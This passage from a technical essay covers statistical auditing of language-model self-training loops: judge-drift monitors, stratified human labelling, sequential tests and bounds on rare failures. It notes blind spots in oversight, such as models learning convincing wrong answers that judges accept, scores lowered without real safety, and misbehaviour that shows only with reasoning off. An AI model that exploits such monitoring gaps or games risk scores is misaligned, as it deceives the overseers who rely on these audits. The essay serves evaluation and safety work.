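In a harder second test, Li told the same judge to grade more strictly, which lowered most scores and could trigger the main monitor. The system also got worse in half the runs. With a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. With a window of 50 items, the HelpSteer2 count fell to 91.

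The number of anchors also matters. With only 50 anchors, graded after every twentieth item, the method detected the more generous judge in just 7% of runs. When Li simulated a much stricter judge with the same 50 anchors, the main monitor usually raised its alarm first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2.

Li also ran an ordinary z-test on the most recent judge–human gaps after every new observation, which the paper describes as the usual industry practice. When nothing had changed, the z-test gave false alarms in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs and 67% of TL;DR runs, while the betting test gave them in 3% of runs on each. The cause is again repeated checking, which affects tests of the judge as much as tests of the model.

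In a self-training loop, the operator can have the judge regrade all 200 anchors at the start of each round, which requires no new human work. The anchors have to stay out of the training data, especially if the loop's own model is the judge. That judge changes every round, so the anchors are more useful for measuring the size of the change than for detecting it.

### Local drops and extra labels

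Li's main monitor runs a separate test for each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. To see whether this was necessary, Li simulated a drop in the helpfulness of creative writing alone, using replies that the strong judge scored low and the cheap judge scored high. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the milder version of this drop, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. The monitor with separate topics detected it in half the runs when the strong judge scored 20% of items, and in about 72% of runs when it scored 30%.

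Pooling hides local damage by averaging it with results from other areas. If an operator has six equally common topics and accuracy falls by 15 points in one of them, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points. Separate tests avoid this averaging, but each one needs stronger evidence. HelpSteer2 has 30 combinations of topic and quality, so to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, each test must reach a wealth of 300 instead of 10.

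Li also tried having the strong judge score more items as evidence of a drop builds up. The judge starts with a small share of the items in each topic, and this share rises towards 100% as the test's wealth approaches its alarm limit. If the starting share is 10%, the judge scores 55% of items when the wealth is halfway to the limit. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the share depends only on past results.

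The rule had a modest benefit. Starting at a 10% share, it caught the mild drop in 47% of runs, at 28% of the cost of having the strong judge score everything. A constant 20% share caught it in 50% of runs, at 33% of that cost. The rule saved more when there was no drop, costing 24% compared with 33% for the constant share. An operator could also use the rule for human labels, buying a few in each topic every round and more in topics where the evidence of a drop is growing.

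The anchors cannot replace those human labels, because grades on the anchors only show whether the judge has changed. Suppose training teaches the model to write convincing wrong answers that the strong judge accepts. The judge hasn't changed, so its grades on the anchors don't move, and the scores on the main monitor stay steady or rise. Neither monitor would raise an alarm, however far the model's true accuracy had fallen.

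## Which inputs should the auditors label?

A model judge can miss convincing wrong answers, so people still have to label some answers themselves. A random sample is hard to improve on by much for measuring overall accuracy, but it can easily miss damage to a small group of inputs. The simplest remedy is to reserve about 25 labels for each group that matters. The judge can also help choose inputs, although rules that rely too heavily on its confidence can do worse than choosing at random.

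### Damage hidden in the average

Suppose 5% of the inputs are questions about medicines, and a round of self-training lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 70% while everything else stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls by one point, to 89%. Detecting that fall in a random sample of all inputs takes about 5,700 labels, even with a known baseline. If auditors label only questions about medicines, the same formula gives about 20 labels, and exact binomial probabilities give 25.

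The usual 200 random labels would include only about ten questions about medicines. A separate test of those ten catches the damage 35% of the time, compared with 11% for the test of overall accuracy. Li's pooled monitor missed a drop in creative writing for the same reason.

These figures assume that the operator knows the old accuracy on medicines, which is unlikely if the last audit also had only ten such questions. It helps to have the old version answer the new questions too. If the old version is right and the new one wrong on 22% of them, and the reverse is true on 2%, about 31 questions are enough.

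An operator who doesn't know where the damage is has to test every group, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups of equal size and the 5% false-alarm rate divided equally among them, each group needs nearly 50 labels, for a total of about 1,000. That is five times the usual budget but still far below 5,700.

### Dividing the labels among strata

Survey statisticians call such groups strata. Let w_h be the share of all inputs that belong to stratum h. People mark n_h randomly chosen answers from that stratum and find a share a_h of them right. The stratified estimate of overall accuracy is then

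w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The weights depend only on the sizes of the strata, so the estimate is right on average even if one stratum gets far more labels than its share. The estimate's variance is the sum of w_h²·p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h over the strata, where stratum h has weight w_h, true accuracy p_h, and n_h labels.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the labels, and equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the variance as small as possible by choosing n_h in proportion to

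w_h·√(p_h(1 − p_h))

Large strata therefore get more labels, and so do strata where accuracy is closer to 50%.

Suppose 75% of the inputs are routine questions with 94% accuracy, 20% are hard questions with 75% accuracy, and 5% are questions about medicines with 90% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 90%. The last column gives the chance of detecting a fall to 70% accuracy on medicines when only that stratum is tested and its baseline is known.

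| Allocation | Routine | Hard | Medicines | 95% interval, overall | Fall on medicines detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 150 | 40 | 10 | ±4.0 points | 35% |
| Neyman | 127 | 62 | 11 | ±3.9 points | 43% |
| Equal | 67 | 67 | 66 | ±4.8 points | 99% |
| 25 for medicines, the rest proportional | 138 | 37 | 25 | ±4.1 points | 81% |

Equal allocation is excellent for medicines, but its overall estimate is only as precise as that from a plain random sample of about 150. Neyman allocation gives the narrowest interval. If accuracy on the hard questions falls from 75% to 60%, it also raises the chance of detecting the fall from 56% to 80%. It does little for medicines because such a small stratum hardly affects the overall variance. Even if the operator knew that accuracy on medicines had already fallen to 70%, Neyman allocation would assign that stratum only 16 labels.

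Reserving 25 labels for medicines seems the best compromise, since it barely widens the overall interval. But if the operator tests all three strata and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, 25 labels catch the fall only 66% of the time, and getting back above 80% takes 33 labels.

Neyman allocation also requires the accuracy in each stratum, which the audit is meant to measure. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out, an auditor has to use the same labels both to learn how much the answers vary and to compute the estimate. The auditor can use last round's accuracies instead, but training since then may have changed them.

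Even knowing the true accuracy in each stratum might not help much. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro into strata by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true accuracies. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation had a much larger error, 4.56 points, because it assigned many labels to confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

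### Complaints and suspicious answers

Choosing answers because they look wrong can distort the estimate of the model's error rate. Suppose users complained about 400 of 10,000 answers. The auditors mark 100 of these, chosen at random, and find 60 wrong. They also mark 100 of the other 9,600, and find 8 wrong. Of the 200 marked answers, 34% are wrong, but this is a poor estimate of the model's overall error rate because complaints make up half the sample and only 4% of all answers.

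The correction is to weight each label by the inverse of its sampling probability. An answer with a complaint had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so it counts as 4 answers, and an answer without one had a 1 in 96 chance, so it counts as 96. The estimated number of wrong answers is

60 × 4 + 8 × 96 = 1,008

or about 10% of the total. With two strata this is just the stratified estimate, but the weights also work when every answer has its own probability.

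The operator now knows a good deal about the complaints, but the overall estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a random sample of 200. This is because most of the mistakes are among the answers nobody complained about, and only half of the labels went to those answers.

If people check only the complaints, the other answers have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for their absence. Even if people marked all 400 complaints and found 240 wrong answers, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 1.6% to 97.6%, depending on the 9,600 answers they didn't check. Checking only answers with low reported confidence creates the same problem, and Choi and colleagues warn that it underrepresents the model's confident mistakes. The trend in complaints is also unreliable, because complaints may fall if training makes wrong answers more convincing.

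### Letting the judge allocate the labels

A judge's scores can define the strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten strata by score and simulated human labelling in proportion to the size of each stratum. Compared with sampling that ignored the scores, this reduced squared error by 7% to 38% on human preference data, and by 66% for one of 19 question-answering systems.

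These savings largely overlap with those from the prediction-powered estimate, which also uses the judge's scores. Once the ten strata were in place, even the best linear correction based on those scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

The next step would be to give fewer labels to strata where the judge is confident, using its probabilities to estimate the variation within each stratum that Neyman allocation requires. Liu and colleagues found that the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase across the 19 systems. In the best case, human verdicts didn't vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so labels were more useful elsewhere. In the worst case, the rule cut one stratum from 25 labels to 5 because the judge gave its answers nearly perfect scores, although people had accepted only 77% of them.

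*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem with an image classifier. Neyman allocation could do worse than a simple random sample unless the predictions behind it were well calibrated, while proportional allocation helped on every task. The gain can also be small. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), varying the sampling rate between two strata saved at most 12.9% of the human labels, even though the judge explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and only 10% in the other.

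Some methods give each answer its own probability of being labelled. Overconfidence is especially harmful with these methods, because an answer with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 answers if it is drawn, so one unexpected mistake can distort the whole estimate. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) reduce this risk by mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with a uniform rate, moving closer to the uniform rate when the uncertainty scores predict errors badly. They prove that, in large samples, the best mixture is at least as precise as uniform or uncertainty-based sampling alone.

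However, a uniform rate is a weak baseline. When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to the 19 question-answering systems, it beat its uniform version on 18 of them but beat proportional sampling from score strata on only four. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, which seems right for a fixed budget of 200 labels.

### SOLD

SOLD, the method by Zhou and colleagues, is for audits that can stop early. It compares two versions of a model and classifies the change in accuracy as an improvement of more than a tolerance δ, a decline of more than δ, or negligible. With a tolerance of two points, the five-point drop in the running example would count as a decline.

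Each question has an outcome Y, which is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge gives a probability for each outcome, and these probabilities imply an average prediction, m. SOLD then draws a question at random, a person labels it, and the method calculates

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over all questions, and r is the question's chance of being drawn divided by its chance under uniform sampling. Z is a prediction-powered estimate from a single label, and on average it equals the true change in accuracy.

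Four sceptics bet on the successive values of Z. The first bets that accuracy has improved by more than δ, and the second that it has worsened by more than δ. The third bets that any improvement is smaller than δ, and the fourth that any decline is smaller than δ. A sceptic wins by reaching a wealth of 40, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision within 5%. The auditors declare an improvement if the first sceptic wins, a decline if the second wins, and a negligible change if the third and fourth both win.

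Neyman allocation works badly here. Suppose the judge assigns a 99% chance that only the new version is right on one question and 0.5% to each of the other two outcomes. On a second question, it assigns each version a 40% chance of being the only one right. These probabilities imply almost no variation on the first question, so auditors using Neyman allocation would label it about a sixth as often as the second.

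But the judge could be wrong about the first question. If only the old version is right, the outcome is 1.985 below the prediction of 0.985, and dividing by a small r makes Z extremely negative. A sceptic betting on an improvement must not go into debt if that happens, so every bet has to be small. Their wealth then grows slowly even if the bad result never happens. If half of all questions were like the first and half like the second, and the tolerance were 5 points, Neyman allocation would limit the sceptic to about a sixth of the stake they could safely place if labelling were proportional to the possible shortfall.

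SOLD therefore sets a floor on each question's labelling probability:

r ≥ t·h

where h is the furthest the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and t is larger for larger bets. (For a sceptic betting on a decline, h is the furthest the outcome could rise above the prediction.) Above the floor, SOLD raises the probability where another label would add the most evidence. As in DISCERN, nobody has to label a question to which both versions give the same short answer.

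Zhou and colleagues tested SOLD on simulated data with 3,000 questions, and on MMLU-Pro with updates such as the one from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. This table shows how many labels other methods needed for each label that SOLD needed, on average:

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, corrected with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, corrected with the judge | 1.64 | 1.82 |
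| Neyman allocation, corrected with the judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| Uniform sampling without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |

The method in the first row differs from SOLD only in drawing questions uniformly, so comparing the two shows what SOLD gains by choosing them. This gain is much smaller than the gain from using the judge at all, and it depends on the judge's accuracy. In the simulations, uniform sampling needed only 1.04 times as many labels as SOLD with an 84.1% accurate judge, and 1.29 times as many with a 99.9% accurate one. Neyman allocation got worse as the judge improved. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one.

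The third test used EVOUNA, a collection of human-marked answers from five question-answering systems. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases, and the other methods that used the judge needed 1.28 to 2.75 times as many on average. In four cases the new system had improved by barely more than the tolerance, and the other methods averaged 1.02 to 1.73 times as many labels as SOLD. These cases were so close to the tolerance that even labelling every question where the answers differed would have taken only about twice as many labels as SOLD.

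No method made a wrong decision on EVOUNA or MMLU-Pro, but the updates in those tests replaced one released model with another rather than training a model on its own answers. When a loop uses its own model as the judge, the judge is likely to be overconfident. In simulations with a very overconfident judge, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels unless it adjusted the judge's probabilities to fit the human labels collected so far, so an operator of such a loop should turn that adjustment on.

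### When a constant rate does as well

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposed labelling items more often when a model is uncertain about them. When items arrive one at a time, its default rule gives equal weight to the model's uncertainty and to a constant labelling rate. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) reran one of the earlier paper's experiments, on a survey of voters, with different weights. Ignoring uncertainty altogether gave slightly narrower intervals than the default, and the pattern was similar on three other datasets.

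Sfyraki and Wang also studied rules that may use everything learned from earlier items but must ignore the current one. They proved that a standard learning method for setting the labelling rate ends up at the highest constant rate the budget allows, so past uncertainty brings no advantage. The theorem doesn't cover rules that look at the current item, as SOLD does, so Li overstates it in citing it as proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed rate. For rules that do look at the current item, Sfyraki and Wang's evidence against using uncertainty comes only from their experiments.

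Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose questions from a fixed benchmark using other models' past results on each question, but uniform sampling still sometimes did better. They attribute this to wrong predictions and to very uneven labelling probabilities, which force small bets. SOLD's floor addresses only the uneven probabilities. By contrast, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a small model could choose test items well enough to evaluate larger models with less data than standard methods need.

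Choosing individual questions is therefore worthwhile when the operator has a whole pool available, the judge has seen the answers, and its confidence predicts its mistakes well. Uniform sampling is about as good when the judge is mediocre, and safer when it is overconfident. SOLD's saving of a few percent hardly seems worth the effort for free text and a judge that is right about 85% of the time.

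### Strata for unknown weak spots

The operator usually doesn't know which topics the next round of self-training will damage, so strata have to be defined by features such as topic, language or length, which can be observed before anyone marks an answer. Strata based on a judge's scores make the overall estimate more precise, but damage to one topic may be spread across several strata. If the strata stay the same from round to round, labels accumulate within each one, so ten labels per round on medicines become 30 after three rounds.

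The number of strata shouldn't be too large, because 200 labels are enough for only eight strata of 25 labels each. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, 100 labels were spread over 40 strata, and 30 of those strata got only two labels each. Halving the number of score levels made the estimate more accurate.

When a computer can check whether the two versions' answers match, the operator can choose where to audit without any human labels. Balachandran's bound also holds within a stratum, so accuracy on medicines can't fall by 20 points unless the two versions disagree on at least 20% of the questions about medicines. The operator can run both versions on a few thousand inputs and reserve the human labels for strata where they often disagree.

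For free text, the operator can use some of the labels to search for damage. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes such a procedure for predicting how different groups of people rate sarcasm. It allocates the first 100 of 200 human labels at random, then directs the rest towards groups whose ratings the model predicts badly, while still sampling partly at random. The group with the largest errors received about 32 labels on average instead of 23.

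Auditors shouldn't confirm a suspected problem with the same labels that led them to suspect it, because the stratum that looks worst often does so by chance. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals for overall accuracy could contain the true value as little as 75% of the time when early results determined where later labels went and the analysis pooled all the labels.

A safer plan is to mark 150 answers in proportion to the size of the strata, pick the stratum that looks worst, and test it with 50 new labels. Suppose there are eight equally common topics, each with a known accuracy of 90%, and one falls to 70%. Using 200 labels and allowing at most 5% false alarms, the possible audits compare as follows:

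| Audit | Chance of detecting the damage |
|---|---|
| One test of overall accuracy | 29% |
| 25 labels per topic, eight tests | 49% |
| 150 labels to find the worst topic, 50 new ones to test it | 76% |

The first 150 labels also give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, although a less precise one than 200 would. This plan works less well if several topics decline slightly, and it can't isolate damage that spans topics, such as mistakes on questions that contain a negation. To find that kind of damage, people can read the wrong answers in the random part of the audit, look for a pattern, and make the inputs that fit it a separate stratum in the next round.

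## What does an audit without failures say about rare failures?

Testing topics separately helps when failures are concentrated in a few of them, but some failures are rare in every topic. A model that is right 90% of the time might also recommend a dangerous dose or delete the wrong file once in 1,000 answers. An audit of 200 labels will probably contain no such failure, and finding none shows only that the failure rate is likely to be below about 1.5%. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day would fail 15,000 times. Some methods give a tighter upper bound from the same number of labels, but they rely on assumptions that self-training can break.

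### The rule of three

If a share p of all answers are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen answers include none is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 labels, the upper bound p is 1.49%. If the true rate were any higher, the audit would have found a failure more than 95% of the time. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule has a long history in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Eypasch and colleagues argued in 1995 for reporting such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred.

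A lower bound takes proportionally more labels, and a single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Labels needed if none is a failure | Labels needed if one is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The model's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is half the limit, an audit of the size in the middle column finds no failures only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about one-thirteenth of the limit.

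Small audits are just as poor at detecting that a rare failure has become more common. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has an 18% chance of appearing in 200 labels. If a round of training doubles its rate to 0.2%, the chance rises to 33%. Detecting that doubling with 80% power takes about 8,000 labels by the formula for a known baseline, or nearer 9,000 with exact probabilities. If the old rate is estimated from a separate audit of the same size, each version of the model needs about 18,500 labels. These figures assume that auditors never mistake a good answer for a failure, which matters a lot at such low rates.

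The bound applies only to the kinds of input and the settings that the auditors sampled. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model behaved on test questions like one trained on good advice alone. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Auditors who found no failures with reasoning on would have learned little about how the same model behaved with reasoning off.

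### Adding up clean audits

Clean audits of earlier versions of the model don't lower the bound on the latest version's failure rate, because each version may have its own rate. After ten clean rounds of 200 labels each, the operator has 2,000 clean labels. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.15% if all of them came from one version, but they come from ten. Suppose the first nine versions never fail and the tenth fails 1.49% of the time. All ten audits will still come out clean 5% of the time, which is the same chance as if the operator had audited only the tenth version.

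The 2,000 labels do limit the average failure rate of the ten versions. The chance that every audit is clean is

(1 − p₁)^200 × (1 − p₂)^200 × … × (1 − p₁₀)^200

and this is never more than it would be if every version had the average rate. The average is therefore below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. That helps an operator estimate how much harm the loop has done so far, but not decide whether to release the latest version.

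Pooling is sound if the latest version's failure rate is no higher than that of any earlier version in the pool. Each factor above is then at most (1 − p₁₀)^200, and the bound of 0.15% applies to the tenth version. This assumption is awkward because the operator runs the audits to find out whether training has made the model worse.

Retraining can raise a low failure rate. Kaplan cites an experiment by Dickson in which nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Even at the higher rate, a sample of 200 labeled answers would include no misaligned ones 26% of the time.

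Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in software. They point out that an attempt to fix a bug can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program may become. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A round of self-training seems worse in this respect, since training can change the model's behaviour anywhere, while a bug fix may alter a few lines.

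If a computer can tell when two versions give the same answer, an audit of the old version can be reused for the new one, and people need to label only the answers that changed. Suppose people found no failures in the old version's answers to 3,000 random questions that the loop has never used. The new version answers the same questions, and 12% of its answers are different. If people label those 360 answers and find no failures, the new version also has 3,000 clean answers, and its failure rate is below 0.1%. This method saves little labelling on free text, where many of the most worrying failures occur, because almost every answer changes.

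### Why testing can't reach very low rates

Butler and Finelli applied this argument to an extreme case, aircraft control software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single test machine would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 machines would take 114 years.

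Engineers had hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models, which use the falling failure rate of successive versions to predict the reliability of the latest. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

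The returns diminish because the bugs that cause the most failures usually show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can simulate its use fast enough to cut the million years to 1.3. Human audits of language models don't get this speedup, because a computer can generate millions of answers overnight but somebody still has to decide whether each one is a failure. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million labels with no failures among them, which is 15,000 rounds of the usual audit.

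Few operators of a self-training loop need a standard close to the one for aircraft. An organisation that can pay for 3,000 labels can reach a bound of 0.1%, though perhaps not every round.

### Prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis can combine the clean audit with the operator's prior beliefs. With a uniform prior, 200 clean labels give a 95% upper bound of 1.48% on the failure rate, almost the same as before. The same calculation gives a 50% chance that the next 200 labels will contain at least one failure.

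A more optimistic prior lowers the bound, but most of the evidence then comes from the prior rather than the audit. To conclude from 200 clean labels that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs a prior worth about 2,800 clean labels. If those labels come from audits of earlier versions, the operator is pooling again and needs the same assumption. Without such labels, the bound mostly reflects the operator's opinion.

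A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an audit's result favors one failure rate over another, whatever someone believed beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. With 200 clean labels, they would lower it only to 47.5%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, however, 200 clean labels would lower it to 27%, so the same audit is much more informative about more common failures.

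Kaur also correctly calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence against a 1% failure rate than a single observed failure. But even one failure favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts.

### Searching for failures

People can also search for failures directly, for example by red teaming, in which testers act as hostile users. If 30 of 1,000 hostile prompts produce a dangerous answer, the testers have proved that the model can fail, even if an audit of thousands of randomly sampled outputs found no failures. But the 3% failure rate on hostile prompts doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

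If prompts like theirs make up 1% of real inputs, they add 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If they make up one input in a million, they add 0.000003 points. Weighting each result by the inverse of its sampling probability would settle the matter, but nobody knows how likely the testers were to write each prompt. (Oversampling a stratum doesn't have this problem, because the operator knows its share of all inputs and draws from it at random.)

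Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that automated searches can err by finding failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing others because they search among the wrong kinds of input.

How much evidence an unsuccessful search provides depends on how well the search distinguishes bad models from acceptable ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a search has a 90% chance of finding a failure in a bad model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one. One unsuccessful search then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% rate. If the chance is 90% for both models, an unsuccessful search doesn't help distinguish them.

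An operator could estimate these chances by running the search on deliberately damaged copies of the model, much as Kaplan tested a set of questions on models trained on known amounts of harmful advice. The estimates may not apply if self-training causes a kind of damage that nobody planted in the copies.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent but keeps track of the probabilities, so it can still give a rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model answers a particular question harmfully. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from the copy, and give each harmful answer a weight of

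(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe copy)

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001 and each harmless one as zero. The estimated failure rate is the average over all 500 answers, 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. At that rate, ordinary sampling from the original model would take 10,000 answers on average to produce the first failure.

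In their tests, this matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Even rare failures matter if users repeat a request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

An audit can use this method only with access to the model's weights, and 500 answers per question is far too many for people to mark, so Angell and colleagues use a model judge. The method also gives a rate for only one question, which may not apply even to a paraphrase. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate from about one in 8 million to 28%.

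More fundamentally, the unsafe copy has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's behaviour into the copy, so that every answer remains possible. But if the copy produces a failure created by self-training no more often than the original does, finding it takes as many samples as before. Methods that search for rare inputs have a similar weakness. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), they often find no input that triggers the behaviour and then report a probability of zero, which an operator could mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

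*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) approaches rare events in stages. About 10% of cases pass each stage, so three stages reach an event with a probability of about one in 1,000. The method needs no access to the model's weights. But the paper studies behaviours that a computer can score, such as overlong or repetitive answers, and its probabilities apply to prompts that a chosen language model would write, not to those of real users.

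### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Most questions have a tiny probability, but the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to rarer scores.

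Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the trend in a straight line shrinks it by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers.

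The method did worse in a later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. According to the paper, the method assumes that the highest scores keep following a straight line and that the test questions include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. A random set of 200 questions has about an 82% chance of missing a kind of input that makes up one in 1,000 questions, and the line then describes only the other kinds.

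Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions for unseen questions, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into two groups, so almost every request had paraphrases in both. Extrapolation can also overestimate probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that one method, QLD, did so most for the rarest events.

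Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. In a self-training loop, human audits could serve as that check.

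### Certifying a low rate with a model judge

A judge can grade thousands of answers, so it might seem the obvious way to certify a low failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this. Let t be the share of failures that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is exactly at the limit α, the judge flags a share of

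f + (t − f)·α

Suppose the failure limit is 1%, and the judge flags t = 90% of failures and f = 2% of acceptable outputs. On average, it will flag 2.88% of outputs from a model at the limit, compared with 2% from a model that never fails. People label a small sample to estimate t and f. The model passes only if the judge's flag rate is far enough below 2.88% to allow for sampling error in that rate and in the estimates of t and f.

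This method works best when failures are fairly common. The main simulation by Feng, Shen and colleagues used a failure-rate limit of 25% and 100 human labels, which would include about 25 failures for a model at the limit. At a limit of 1%, 200 labels would include about two. A clean audit includes none, so it can't be used to estimate t. The bound on the chance of wrongly certifying a bad model also has an error term that shrinks only as people label more failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

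False flags are a problem even if the operator knows t from other data. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures. Under the condition that Feng, Shen and colleagues derive, using the judge is better than using human labels alone only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.2% of acceptable answers. If it wrongly flags 2% of them and grades 10,000 answers, the operator needs about 1,900 human labels for an 80% chance of certifying a model that never fails, whereas 299 are enough without the judge.

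People can remove the judge's false flags by checking every flagged answer. If the judge flags 200 of 10,000 answers and people find no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(10,000·t), where t is the fraction of failures the judge catches. That is 0.03% if the judge catches 90% of failures, but 0.3% if it catches 10%. The judge therefore helps a great deal if its detection rate is known. After a round of self-training, the operator would need to know that rate for the new version's failures, including kinds that no one has seen yet.

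## What happens when the human labels are wrong?

The calculations so far have assumed that people always mark answers correctly, but auditors reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. If they do this at the same rate every round, a real drop looks smaller than it is, and the operator in the running example needs about 400 labels instead of 250. Error rates that change between rounds are more dangerous because they can hide a real drop or make accuracy appear to fall when it hasn't. On very hard questions, the model may be right more often than the people marking its answers.

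### How a drop shrinks

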